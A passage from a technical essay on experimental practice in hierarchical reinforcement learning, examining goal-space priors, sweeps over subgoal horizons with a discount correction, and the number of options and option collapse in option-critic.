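where $D$ is a distance and $\tilde{s}$ is a random state from the agent's stored experience. Minimising $D(\phi(s_{t+k}), p)$ brings the prediction close to the point that the agent actually reached, while the logarithm pushes the points for random states away from the prediction. The goal space therefore tends to keep quantities that the agent's actions change in a predictable way, such as position. An autoencoder has to reconstruct everything, including joint velocities that vary a lot and matter little. Nachum and colleagues blame this for its poor results.

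In a harder version of the tasks, they replaced the ant's x,y coordinates in the observation with a top-down picture of 5 by 5 pixels. Their method still recovered a space that looked much like an x,y map. HIRO's hand-chosen goal space did much worse with pictures than with coordinates. A hand-chosen goal space may therefore work only if someone has already put the right quantities into the observation.

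The learned space also kept some of the designers' guidance. The algorithm learned what each dimension represented, but Nachum and colleagues set the number of dimensions to two, the same as the oracle, and limited subgoals to ±10 in each, the limit that HIRO used for x and y. Given what one extra dimension did to the robot arm, a sweep over one, two, four and eight dimensions would be a valuable addition.

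They also checked what a learned space represents. In the maze where the ant pushes a block, they shifted the ant's coordinates in the observation, then the block's, and measured how far each shift moved the point in the goal space. The block's coordinates had much more influence, which makes sense because the task reward depends mainly on where the block is. Any author with a learned goal space could easily run this check, and readers would then know whether "learned subgoals" means places, poses or something else.

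### What the theoretical guarantee is worth

The loss function comes from the same theory as the single-step bound on suboptimality, $\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} R_{max}\,\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 198, and the largest possible loss is 200. The bound therefore rules out almost no loss, even when subgoals reproduce the effect of every action to within 1%.

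Nachum and colleagues also prove a version for subgoals that last $c$ steps. Its multiplier simplifies to

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^c)}\, R_{max}$$

At $c = 10$ this is about 2,070, so the same $\epsilon$ gives a bound of about 21, roughly a tenth of the possible range. The bound looks much tighter, but $\epsilon$ now has to cover every possible ten-step behaviour instead of every individual action. Here $\epsilon$ is a weighted average of the mismatch at each step, with 91% of the weight on the last step.

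Simulated robots create a further problem, because total variation measures whether two distributions put their probability on the same states and ignores how far apart the states are. In a deterministic simulator, an ant that ends up a millimetre from the intended state counts as a complete mismatch, which makes $\epsilon$ at least 0.91 and the bound far greater than 200. The theory also assumes a modified intrinsic reward, which Nachum and colleagues could only approximate in practice. The theory is useful as a source of training objectives, but an author can't cite it in place of an experiment.

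### The x-y prior

Research on learning skills without a task reward faces the same choice under a different name. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN, which trains a set of skills to be distinguishable from each other. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the state and guesses which skill $z$ is running. The skill's reward is

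$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill and $p$ is the probability of picking that skill at random.

Suppose an ant has ten skills, and in each one it stands on the same spot in a different pose. A discriminator given the whole state can identify every skill with certainty, so each skill earns the maximum reward of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ per step. If the discriminator is given only the ant's x,y position, it can do no better than chance, and every skill earns 0. The x-y prior therefore rewards skills only for taking the ant to different places, not for other differences in behavior.

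The ant in these experiments has 111 observed quantities. Without the prior, it learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line. Restricting the discriminator to the ant's centre of mass made the skills work better in a task where the ant had to visit five waypoints in order.

Eysenbach and colleagues disclosed this well. They labelled the result as including a prior, said that no other experiment in the paper used that prior, and wrote that they "perform better on hierarchical tasks when incorporating more supervision".

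Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019) named the x-y prior in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*. Their method, DADS, rewards a skill when its effect on the next state is predictable and differs from the effects of other skills. For the ant, they restricted the prediction to x and y. They state that all their quantitative benchmarks with the ant use skills learned with this prior, both for DADS and for the DIAYN baseline, which needed it to learn competitive navigation skills.

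Giving both methods the x-y prior makes the comparison between them fairer. The model-based reinforcement learning baseline, which learns to predict the effect of each primitive action, didn't have this prior, even though the test was to walk to a given x,y position. DADS did much better than this baseline, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of the prior. Sharma and colleagues credit the result partly to having the right priors.

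Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroevolution Is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, tested the effect of removing the prior from variants of DADS and DIAYN that add the environment's reward to the diversity reward. They divided the open plane on which their ant moved into 1,024 cells and measured coverage as the number of cells in which some policy ended an episode. When they retrained without the prior, using five random seeds, final coverage fell by about three quarters for the DADS variant and by 40% for the DIAYN variant.

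These are large effects, but the measure favours the prior. Without it, the agents sought diversity across the whole state, including joint angles, but the score counted only diversity of position. The environment's reward also penalised energy use, which discouraged the ant from moving. Chalumeau and colleagues expect the prior to matter less, though still significantly, where the reward helps the agent to explore. They had also chosen a higher weight for the diversity reward on this task, and do not mention retuning it after removing the prior. So the drop shows how much these methods relied on the prior to spread out across a plane, but not that the skills learned without it were worse for other purposes.

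Another of their experiments suggests that such skills can be useful. They trained a simulated cheetah to run, without an x-y prior, and then trained a high-level policy to choose among its skills on a track with hurdles. The cheetah consistently jumped over several hurdles in a row with skills from the DIAYN variant, but not with skills from the DADS variant.

### Are such priors legitimate?

Like any other built-in bias, an x-y prior is legitimate when the paper declares it. Someone who builds a delivery robot knows that it will have to travel, and making the robot discover this would be wasteful. Eysenbach and colleagues present the prior as a simple way to add supervision when it is available.

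But the prior also affects what a result is evidence for. If a paper declares an x-y prior and its method succeeds in a maze, the result shows that the method works when somebody supplies the right coordinates. A broader claim requires tests on tasks where the right coordinates are different or less obvious.

Gehring and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks rarely include such tasks. From early grid worlds to recent simulated robots, most have been navigation problems, in which the main skill required is moving the centre of mass. The prior in an x,y goal space suits these problems, so researchers who rely on these benchmarks will tend to find that x,y goal spaces are excellent, and an ablation on the same benchmarks would support that conclusion.

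Their own experiment shows how to avoid this. They described a two-legged robot with five features: its forward position, its height, the rotation of its torso and the position of each foot. These give 31 possible goal spaces, from a single feature to all five. They pre-trained one low-level policy to reach targets in any of these spaces, then trained high-level policies for each space on seven tasks, including jumping hurdles, ducking under bars, climbing stairs, kicking a ball at a goal and balancing a pole. Because all 31 spaces shared the same low-level policy, differences in the quality of separately trained skills could not distort the comparison.

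No goal space was best on every task. The three features for position, height and torso rotation worked well on most tasks but poorly for crossing gaps and for kicking the ball, which required control of the feet. With all five features, the agent learned something on every task, although more specific spaces generally did better.

Using all five features often lowered the score only modestly. With longer training, the full space scored 15.0 on the hurdles, the same as the best space for that task. It scored 10.8 against the best space's 12.7 when hurdles alternated with bars, and 790 against 868 on pole balancing. These are averages over nine runs, which varied a fair amount. They suggest that a general goal space is a reasonable default when the designer has already removed the clearly irrelevant quantities, as Gehring and colleagues did by picking the five features.

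Few groups would have enough computing power to run the whole experiment. Testing 31 spaces on seven tasks, with nine runs for each combination, takes 1,953 runs. Gehring and colleagues report that training one high-level policy takes about two days on one graphics processor, so the experiment would take almost 4,000 processor-days. The protocol above requires only 100 runs, because it tests the chosen space and its four replacements on one navigation task and one other task, with ten seeds for each combination.

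### Whether learned goal spaces have caught up

In the 2018 ant results, a learned goal space had already come close to x,y coordinates, with its number of dimensions and their range set by hand. Chalumeau and colleagues provide a second comparison, from outside hierarchical reinforcement learning. They tested two evolutionary methods that collect a large, varied set of policies. MAP-Elites sorts policies by the x,y position where they end up, while AURORA sorts them by a code that an autoencoder learns from their trajectories.

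On the four tasks where the score was also based on x,y position, AURORA had the higher median on two and MAP-Elites on the other two. In the open plane, for example, AURORA scored 400,000 and MAP-Elites 304,000, but in the ant maze AURORA scored 2.2 million and MAP-Elites 3.0 million. With five seeds and wide variation between them, this is close to a draw. It is still a good result for AURORA's learned code, because the score favoured MAP-Elites.

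Recent work addresses harder problems, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and must reach any of many goals. Wibault and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods for these problems tend to make one of the two possible mistakes in choosing a goal space. HIQL (2023) learns an encoding based on how valuable a state is for reaching a goal. Two targets can be equally valuable and still require different actions, so the encoding may merge targets that the agent needs to tell apart. The more recent SHARSA uses the entire target state as the subgoal. This loses no information, but it makes "two metres further down the corridor" a different instruction at every point in the maze.

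Wibault and colleagues' own method, Q-Shaped Options, trains one encoder with two signals. The low-level policy's value estimates push apart targets that require different actions. The high-level policy's estimates encourage the encoder to merge targets that lead to equally good outcomes. They prove that the encoding is control-sufficient if the low-level estimates are exact. They have no such proof for the merging, which they describe as a tendency they observed in practice. On a range of locomotion and manipulation tasks, the method outperformed the alternatives they tested, and it made progress on some tasks where all the others failed completely.

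This is clear progress in learning goal spaces, but it doesn't settle whether learned spaces now match coordinates chosen by an expert. Wibault and colleagues set out to improve on earlier methods that use learned encodings or whole states as subgoals, and a method could beat those without matching a well-chosen x,y space. In Q-Shaped Options, a person also still sets the number of steps each option covers during training, and a rule written separately for each environment defines when the agent has reached its goal. If that rule checks only x,y position, the task still depends on the designer's choice of coordinates, even though the goal space no longer does.

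An oracle like the one Nachum and colleagues used in 2018 would directly test the choice of goal space on the newer benchmarks. It would require one more set of training runs per task, with hand-chosen coordinates in place of the learned encoding. On manipulation tasks, researchers would first have to decide which coordinates an expert would choose, and the difficulty of that decision would indicate how useful a learned space is there.

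## Testing the time horizon of subgoals

The record for HIRO lists no value for the subgoal horizon $c$ and no tested alternative. Although $c$ is a single number, it controls several things at once, and a careless sweep over it can even change the agent's objective.

### What the horizon changes

In an episode of 500 steps, the high-level policy makes 50 decisions at $c = 10$ and 10 decisions at $c = 50$. Fewer decisions make learning and planning easier, as Klissarov and colleagues argue, but they also give the high-level policy less experience. A million environment steps give it 100,000 transitions at $c = 10$ and 20,000 at $c = 50$.

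The horizon also limits how far away a useful subgoal can lie. The robot with the tray can cover 5 metres in 10 steps and 25 metres in 50. Neither leg of its trip is longer than 5 metres, so $c = 10$ suits it well. At $c = 50$, one subgoal has to last for the whole trip. If the high-level policy outputs the counter's position, the intrinsic reward favours driving straight at it, into the wall beside the doorway. The low-level policy would then have to learn the detour, which the high-level policy handles at $c = 10$. At $c = 1$, the high-level policy has to pick a new point every half metre, which saves no decisions.

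The low-level policy receives a new subgoal every $c$ steps. In 500 steps, the subgoal changes 49 times at $c = 10$ and 9 times at $c = 50$. If the policy looks about 100 steps ahead and $c$ is 10, most of the rewards it is trying to predict belong to subgoals it hasn't received yet. A larger $c$ keeps the subgoal fixed for longer, but the policy may keep pursuing one that no longer makes sense. Part of any effect of $c$ may also come from exploration alone.

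### How a sweep can change the objective

Suppose the high-level policy discounts by $\gamma$ once per decision. Its successive decisions then have weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$, which add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This sum is the effective horizon, a common measure of how far ahead an agent looks, counted here in decisions. Each decision lasts $c$ steps, so in environment steps the effective horizon is

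$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 1,000 steps for $c = 10$ and 5,000 steps for $c = 50$. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) uses a slightly different formula for agents that repeat each action $k$ times. It converts the discount to its single-step equivalent, $\gamma^{1/k}$, and takes $1/(1-\gamma^{1/k})$ as the effective horizon. For $k = 10$ and $k = 50$, that gives 995 and 4,975 steps, so the simpler expression is close enough.

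The difference can change which reward the agent should prefer. Suppose it can collect either a reward of 1 at step 100 or a reward of 1.2 at step 400. At $c = 10$, the early reward is worth $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ and the late one $1.2 \times 0.99^{40} \approx 0.80$, so the agent should take the early one. At $c = 50$, they are worth 0.98 and 1.11, so it should wait. An experiment that compared these two agents would therefore change the objective as well as the horizon.

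To correct this, the author first chooses a discount for a single environment step, $\gamma_{step}$, and then sets the per-decision discount to $\gamma_{step}^{\,c}$. The rewards within a subgoal need discounting too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, gives the equation for options of any length. For a subgoal that lasts $c$ steps, it becomes

$$Q(s_t, g_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{c-1} \gamma_{step}^{\,j} R_{t+j} + \gamma_{step}^{\,c}\, V(s_{t+c})\right]$$

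The table compares the two conventions. In the corrected columns $\gamma_{step} = 0.998$, which gives an effective horizon of 500 steps.

| $c$ | Decisions in 500 steps | Effective horizon at 0.99 per decision | Weight of a reward at step 400 | Corrected discount per decision | Corrected weight at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 steps | 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,000 steps | 0.67 | 0.980 | 0.45 |
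| 50 | 10 | 5,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.905 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 5 | 10,000 steps | 0.96 | 0.819 | 0.45 |

The $c = 1$ row matters most. Without the correction, an agent at $c = 1$ barely values a reward 400 steps away, so it may fail for reasons unrelated to how long it holds a subgoal.

Authors can check their code on a task that never ends and gives a reward of −1 at every step. With both parts of the correction, the value is $-1/(1-\gamma_{step})$ for every $c$, or −500 here. With a fixed discount of 0.99 per decision and a plain sum of rewards within each subgoal, the value is −1,000 at $c = 10$ and −5,000 at $c = 50$. Such large differences in value estimates can also affect how well a neural network trains.

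The confound does least harm when the only reward is for reaching one goal and the environment is deterministic, because the quickest route is then the best one at any discount between 0 and 1. The strength of the learning signal still changes, as the weights at step 400 show.

The correction can make training less stable at small $c$, because the per-decision discount has to be close to 1. In *Spectral Alignment*'s experiments, agents did better with a lower discount and more repetition than with a high discount and less repetition, for a similar effective horizon. So a corrected sweep may favour long horizons partly because they are easier for the learning algorithm. This is a real consequence of $c$, since keeping the same objective with a short horizon requires the higher discount. Repeating two or three points of the sweep with a fixed per-decision discount would show how much the discount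 convention matters. It would also be useful to vary the high-level discount separately, as *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) does.

### The protocol

1. Test $c = 1$ and values that span at least a factor of ten, spaced by ratio, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. If the best value is at the end of the range, extend the range.
2. Keep $\gamma_{step}$ fixed and compute the per-decision discount from it.
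3. List every other setting that depends on $c$, such as the limits on subgoals or the low-level policy's discount, and state whether it changed during the sweep.
4. Run a separate sweep for each family of tasks, such as navigation and manipulation.
5. Report every result with its spread across seeds, give $c$ in environment steps, and explain how the final value was picked.

Testing five time horizons with ten seeds each, on one task from each of two families, takes 100 runs, as many as the test of the goal space.

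Setting $c = 1$ works as a control, because a subgoal that lasts one step gives the agent no behaviour that a flat policy couldn't produce. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the hierarchy in this case as "vacuous". If performance is as good at $c = 1$ as at longer horizons, holding subgoals for longer isn't helping. An agent at $c = 1$ still differs from a flat baseline because it has two policies and an intrinsic reward, which affect training, so it is worth running both.

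*When to Re-Plan* (2026) tested subgoals outside control, by giving a language model internal subgoals while it predicted text. The model's loss, where lower is better, was 1.640 with no subgoals and 1.674 with a new subgoal at every step. Holding each subgoal for two steps reduced the loss to 1.638, and holding it for three reduced it to 1.544. Comparing the first two settings shows that the subgoal machinery alone made the model slightly worse, so the benefit came from keeping each subgoal for long enough.

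Horizons from different papers may be in different units, because many agents repeat each action for several frames. In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026), the default horizon of 5 corresponds to 25 environment steps, so a direct comparison of that 5 with HIRO's horizon would be off by a factor of five.

The explanation of how the final value was chosen can be short. In the work on language-model agents, the method discourages subgoals shorter than 2 turns or longer than 8, and the appendix states that neither threshold was tuned. The upper threshold is based on 113 solved episodes of ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. These episodes averaged 5.61 phases, and the 50-turn limit allows about 8.9 turns per phase. This is good disclosure, and it also shows that the threshold is relocated specification, because setting it required solved examples of the task.

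### Sweeps of how long a subgoal lasts

Zhang, Yu and Xu (2021) introduced HIDIO in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning by Discovering Intrinsic Options*. Its high-level policy outputs a vector with no preset meaning, and the low-level policy learns to turn different vectors into recognisably different behaviour. They tested horizons of 1, 3 and 5 steps on four simulated robot tasks, with three seeds each. With a horizon of 1, the agent learned more slowly on two tasks and failed to learn the other two. Results at 3 and 5 were similar, except on a navigation task, where 5 was better.

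This sweep avoids the discount confound, since the paper's objective sets the high-level discount to $\gamma^c$. The low-level policy's discount also depends on $c$. In the version used for the sweep, the low-level return excludes rewards after the current option ends, so at $c = 1$ it includes only the immediate reward. The poor result at $c = 1$ may therefore be due to this restriction as well as to the short subgoal horizon.

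The range is also narrow. Episodes last 100 or 200 steps, so even the longest horizon leaves at least 20 decisions in a full episode. On the navigation task, the best value was the highest one tested, so 10 or 20 might have been better still. Zhang, Yu and Xu used 3 for their main results and say they chose it heuristically.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a wider range of horizons in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*. Their method, HESS, learns its goal space and seeks out subgoals in little-visited areas. They tried horizons of 10, 20, 50 and 100 on a version of Ant Push with image observations and 500-step episodes, and the agent did best at 20 and 50. They concluded that the horizon, $c$, seemed to influence performance more than any other setting they varied.

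They list a discount of 0.99 for both levels, with no adjustment for $c$. A reward at step 400 would then be discounted to 0.67 of its value at the shortest horizon and 0.96 at the longest. The difference is noticeable but probably too small to explain the whole result, especially as the agent is rewarded only for reaching one target.

A bigger difficulty is that $c$ also shapes HESS's goal space. The training loss encourages the goal map to place consecutive states close together and states $c$ steps apart far from each other, so each horizon in the sweep came with a different goal map. To separate the two effects, an author could keep the interval in the loss at 50 and vary only how long a subgoal lasts.

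Li and colleagues then used $c = 50$ for every task and baseline, including tasks with 1,000-step episodes. They present the shared settings as a sign of robustness. The good results show that one horizon can work on several tasks, but performance depended on $c$ in the only sweep over it.

In *Select-to-Act* (2026), by Zhang, Koziak and Guo, the high-level policy chooses a sentence from a set of written instructions, and the low-level policy follows it for a fixed number of steps, the horizon. The task is a small grid world in which the player has to work out from the text how to beat monsters. *Select-to-Act* tests horizons from 1 to 40 steps. Results were similar from 5 to 20, slightly worse at 40, and noticeably worse and more variable at 1.

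They ran this sweep on their hardest setting, with three runs per value, and the agent won only about 29% of its games at the default horizon of 10. Two earlier methods won 24%. With so little room between the default and a weak baseline, a fairly flat curve is not surprising. A second sweep on an easier setting, where the agent won up to 99% of games, would show whether the plateau from 5 to 20 holds when the agent can solve the task. They also list a fixed high-level discount of 0.99, so the effective horizon at $c = 1$ would be a tenth of that at the default, which may account for some of the drop.

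### Sweeps of how far ahead a subgoal lies

Some recent methods learn from a fixed dataset and output a new subgoal at every step. Their "subgoal step" sets how many steps ahead in a recorded trajectory the training target is. It affects how far away the subgoals are, but not how long each one is used.

*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Choi, Lee and Seo, 2026) varied this spacing together with the number of subgoals. Its agent generates a chain of subgoals, from the farthest to the nearest, and then an action. The tests used chains of 1, 2 and 5 subgoals, with spacings of 10, 50 and 100 steps for an ant in two mazes and 5, 10 and 20 steps for a robot arm. The arm had to arrange two cubes in one task and carry out a sequence such as unlocking, opening and placing in the other ("scene"). The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over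 eight seeds.

| Task | Subgoals | Shortest spacing | Middle spacing | Longest spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 1 | 59 | 90 | 86 |
| | 2 | 61 | 90 | 92 |
| | 5 | 41 | 92 | 81 |
| Giant ant maze | 1 | 10 | 66 | 44 |
| | 2 | 32 | 78 | 44 |
| | 5 | 33 | 61 | 53 |
| Two cubes | 1 | 53 | 54 | 32 |
| | 2 | 16 | 27 | 8 |
| | 5 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Scene | 1 | 78 | 78 | 74 |
| | 2 | 1 | 8 | 50 |
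| | 5 | 30 | 29 | 23 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that navigation is more sensitive to the spacing of subgoals, and manipulation to their number. Their results mostly support this. In the large maze, the number of subgoals hardly matters at a spacing of 50, while in the scene task, adding a second subgoal at a spacing of 10 cuts success from 78% to 8%. They suggest that waypoints in a maze only need to give a rough direction, whereas a dense chain of subgoals leaves a robot arm too little freedom for precise movements.

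On the scene task, success stays between 74% and 78% at every spacing with one subgoal, but ranges from 1% to 50% over the same spacings with two. An author who tested only with one subgoal could have called the method robust to spacing, so the joint sweep was worth running here too.

The weight on the subgoal part of the loss complicates the comparison. It follows a rule of thumb, $1/k$, where $k$ is the spacing. In a separate test in the giant maze, success was 79% with a weight of 0.02, but 66% with 0.1 and 65% with 0.01. Choi and colleagues don't say whether the weight changed with the spacing in the joint sweep, so it may have contributed to the differences. They acknowledge that performance depends heavily on both the number and the spacing of subgoals, and that a person has to set them in advance.

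*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* also reports a joint sweep, with an even larger effect in a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block. Plans of 25 subgoals spaced 1 model step apart succeeded 6% of the time, while plans of 5 subgoals spaced 5 model steps apart succeeded 96% of the time. Both cover the same total distance, so a sweep over that distance alone would not have shown this difference.

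At the other extreme, *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (Koirala and Fleming, 2025) varied the subgoal step from 5 to 500 in two environments, a much wider range than in the other sweeps, and found little effect. Success peaked slightly between 25 and 100 steps and did not fall much even at 5 or 500.

But Koirala and Fleming's final agent has no hierarchy when it acts. During training, one network learns to propose subgoals and to act on them, and then learns to choose actions directly from the final goal. The agent therefore never holds a subgoal for 500 steps, or even for 5. If a subgoal would lie beyond the final goal or the end of the recorded trajectory, the training code also moves it back to that point. With a subgoal step of 500, many subgoals are probably just the final goal, which turns much of the training into ordinary goal-reaching.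 The result is good evidence that this method still works with different subgoal steps in these two environments, but it offers little guidance on choosing $c$ for an agent like HIRO. Koirala and Fleming also still set the subgoal step to 25, 50 or 100 depending on the environment.

### Why the results disagree, and what a flat curve is worth

Part of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "horizon", but the size of the task also matters. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) tests horizons from 5 to 75 steps, with eight seeds per value. For a point mass in a medium maze, success was highest at 25 steps, at 84%. With the same method and point mass in a giant maze, success kept rising, from 22.5% at 5 steps to 72.25% at 75, so the best horizon may be longer than any tested. For an ant in the medium maze, success stayed between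 89.75% and 96.5% at all horizons tested.

The best time horizon for subgoals also depends on the type of task. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports poor performance at very short subgoal steps, a plateau around 20 to 25, and a possible decline at longer ones. It recommends larger values for navigation and smaller ones for fine manipulation, and describes this rule as needing no tuning per task. However, a person must still know which type of task the agent faces to apply the rule, so it belongs in the record of design choices.

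These patterns mean that a narrow sweep can miss the effect of the horizon. For the point mass in the large maze, success was 88.25% at 50 steps and 88.75% at 75, but 45.75% at 5. Testing only 50 and 75 would have shown almost no sensitivity. HIDIO's results were similar at horizons of 3 and 5, but those values differ by a factor of less than two, so the results are weak evidence about a horizon of 10. They are still useful to someone who plans to run HIDIO on similar tasks and wants to know whether the choice between 3 and 5 matters.

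A claim that a method is robust to the subgoal horizon should state the task and the range of horizons it covers. For example, "success stayed within 7 points from 5 to 75 steps for the ant in the medium maze" is a strong claim that a reader can check. A general claim of robustness would be false, because the method was not robust for the point mass in the giant maze in the same sweep.

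## Testing the number of options

Even when an agent learns when to end its options, the designer still has to choose the number of options, $K$. In their option-critic experiments, Bacon and colleagues used four and eight options in a four-room grid world, two to four in a pinball game, and eight in their main Atari runs. More recent papers still set the number by hand, including *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), which also uses option-critic.

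The obvious test is to plot performance against the number of options, $K$. The curve can rise even when the agent does not benefit from behaviours that last several steps, as happened with option-critic in the four-room grid world.

### Why the curve is hard to read

Liu and Jing (2026) point out in *When Do Options Help?* that adding options simultaneously changes the temporal structure of behaviour, the capacity of the low-level policy and the share of decisions that the high-level policy makes.

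How much capacity each extra option adds depends on the implementation. In a grid world with 104 free cells and four actions, each option has its own table of 416 action preferences, so eight options have eight times as many preferences as one. In the Atari version of option-critic, the options share most of one neural network. With 18 actions, each extra option adds only about 10,000 weights on top of a shared layer of 512 units.

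The share of decisions made by the high-level policy is easier to overlook. With eight options that each last a single step, the high-level policy chooses among up to eight suggested actions at every step. It can act well as long as one of the suggestions is good, even if every option would get stuck on its own. Performance can therefore rise with $K$ even if no option is a useful skill.

### Option collapse and the termination penalty

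The number of options a paper reports may also differ from the number the agent uses. *Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022) shows an option-critic agent with four options. One option was in control 88% of the time, another 12%, and the other two never ran. This is one form of option collapse. In another, every option ends after a single step. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) reports that this happened quickly in Atari games without measures to prevent it. *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) describes a third form, in which several options learn much the same behaviour.

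The way option-critic learns its termination rule explains why options get so short. Training adjusts the probability of stopping according to the advantage of the current option, which is the expected return from carrying on minus the expected return from choosing afresh:

$$A(s', o) = Q(s', o) - V(s')$$

A negative advantage makes stopping more likely. If the high-level policy always picks the option with the highest estimated value, $V(s')$ equals that value, so the advantage can never be positive. Training then raises the probability of stopping wherever another option looks better, and never lowers it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) note in *The Termination Critic* that noise in the value estimates is enough to make another option look better.

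The usual remedy is a termination penalty. Harb and colleagues charge the agent a cost $\eta$ each time it ends an option, which in effect replaces $A(s', o)$ with $A(s', o) + \eta$. The constant $\xi$ that Bacon and colleagues used in Atari is a special case. If an option continues with probability $\rho$ at every step, its average cost per step is

$$(1 - \gamma\rho)\,\eta$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty per step is $\eta$ for an option that always stops after one step and about $0.11\eta$ for one that continues with probability 0.9.

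Harb and colleagues describe the penalty as representing the computation needed to make a decision. However, they chose the range of penalties to suit the scale of the value estimates in the games and did not base it on measured computing time. Like $\xi$, the penalty counts as relocated specification.

The choice of penalty can make a large difference. In one version of the method, which counts only the immediate penalty for ending an option, $\eta = 0.02$ was the best of three values in all four games. In the other version, which also counts future penalties, the scores were erratic. In Asterix, the agent scored 1,950 without a penalty, 700 at $\eta = 0.01$, 8,700 at 0.025 and 2,450 at 0.03. Harb and colleagues report one score per setting and no spread across runs, so some of the variation may be noise. Harutyunyan and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as "highly sensitive" to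 this setting.

Other remedies also involve design choices. Harutyunyan and colleagues train each option to end in a small, predictable set of states, regardless of the task reward. This avoids a penalty weight but assumes that options ending this way are good ones. In a four-room grid with changing goals, their agent learned faster than option-critic with a penalty. Their plot includes every setting they ran for both methods, which makes the comparison more convincing.

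Chunduru and Precup give each option a learned mask over its input, so that different options respond to different features. Two weights, both set by hand, control the masks. They are 4 and 2 in the grid world, and 500 and 0.02 in Atari, where the second weight has a different role. Kamat and Precup reward options for behaving differently from each other, and also set the weight of that reward by hand. They took $K = 2$ from the code they built on, which had only been tested with two options. When they tried more options on four simulated robot tasks, learning slowed as $K$ grew.

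### One option is enough in FourRooms

Liu and Jing returned to the four-room grid world, FourRooms, because it is small enough to solve exactly. The goal is in the east doorway and the agent starts in any of the other 103 cells. Moves always work in one of the five versions, and in the other four the agent sometimes slips to a neighbouring cell or jumps to a random one. In the main experiment, the agent earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Liu and Jing kept the original option-critic settings and used 350 random seeds for each value of $K$, with the same seeds in every condition to compare runs in pairs.

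They also separated what an agent had learned from how randomly it acted. After 1,000 training episodes, they froze the policies, switched off added exploration within the options, and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal from the known movement probabilities, capped at 1,000. This calculation has no sampling error, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from the training seeds.

In the original algorithm, an option explores only through the randomness of its own policy. To test whether this was enough, Liu and Jing trained each agent for 500 episodes, then continued training it in two separate branches. One branch continued unchanged. The other used the same learning rule, but its low-level policy took a random action 10% of the time. The table gives the expected steps at the end of training, averaged over the five versions.

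| $K$ | Steps without added exploration | Steps with exploration restored | Seeds that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 350 of 350 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 344 of 350 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 211 of 350 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 138 of 350 |

Without added exploration, going from one option to eight cuts the number of steps by more than 80%. This is weaker support for having more options than it seems, because a single option with exploration restored does about as well as eight options without it. The one-option agent also improved quickly once exploration was restored, from 318.7 steps when the branches split to 156.1 ten episodes later.

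### How an option gets stuck

The cause is an inherited combination of two settings. Each option stores a preference $w(s, a)$ for every action in every cell, and a softmax function turns the preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{w(s, a)}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much more probable the option's policy makes actions with higher preference values. At a low temperature, small differences in preference become large differences in probability. Bacon and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001.

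After each action, the learning rule changes the preferences in proportion to the action's advantage, which is how much better the action seems than the option's average. The learning rate is 0.25 and the softmax divides the preferences by a temperature of 0.001, so each advantage is in effect multiplied by $0.25 / 0.001 = 250$.

Suppose the four actions in a cell start out equally likely and the first one the option tries has an estimated advantage of 0.008. This opens a gap of $250 \times 0.008 = 2$ between its exponent and the others, so its probability rises from 25% to

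$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 3} \approx 71\%$$

An advantage of 0.032 would raise it to about 99.9%. Both advantages are small when the goal is worth 1, and early in training they come from value estimates that contain almost no information, so which action is favored is close to arbitrary.

An option that chooses one action in a cell with a probability of 99.9% has little chance to correct a mistake. It tries each of the other three actions only about once in 3,000 visits to the cell. Choosing the likely action produces almost no change, because the size of an update depends on how unlikely the action was. Random exploration fixes this by making the option try the alternatives often enough to learn from them.

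Liu and Jing call this failure "policy necrosis". An option is necrotic in a cell if it has settled on an action that no optimal policy would take there.

### Why extra options helped

Extra options helped the agents that lacked exploration because different options got stuck in different cells. Liu and Jing measured this on the version of the grid with the most frequent random jumps. They changed the reward to −1 for every step, which makes acceptable actions easy to identify because they are the ones that shorten the path to the goal.

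In that setting, the average option was necrotic in about 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. The chance that every option was necrotic in the same cell fell from 59% with one option to 36.5% with two, 15.5% with four and 4% with eight. Expected steps fell from 960 to 221. In the main experiment, with the original reward, this chance of every option being necrotic fell from 47.5% to 3.3%, while the average option was still necrotic in about half of the cells.

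If the options had failed independently, the chance of all eight failing together would have been $0.594^8$, or about 1.5%. The actual figure of 3.9% corresponds to about 6.2 independent options:

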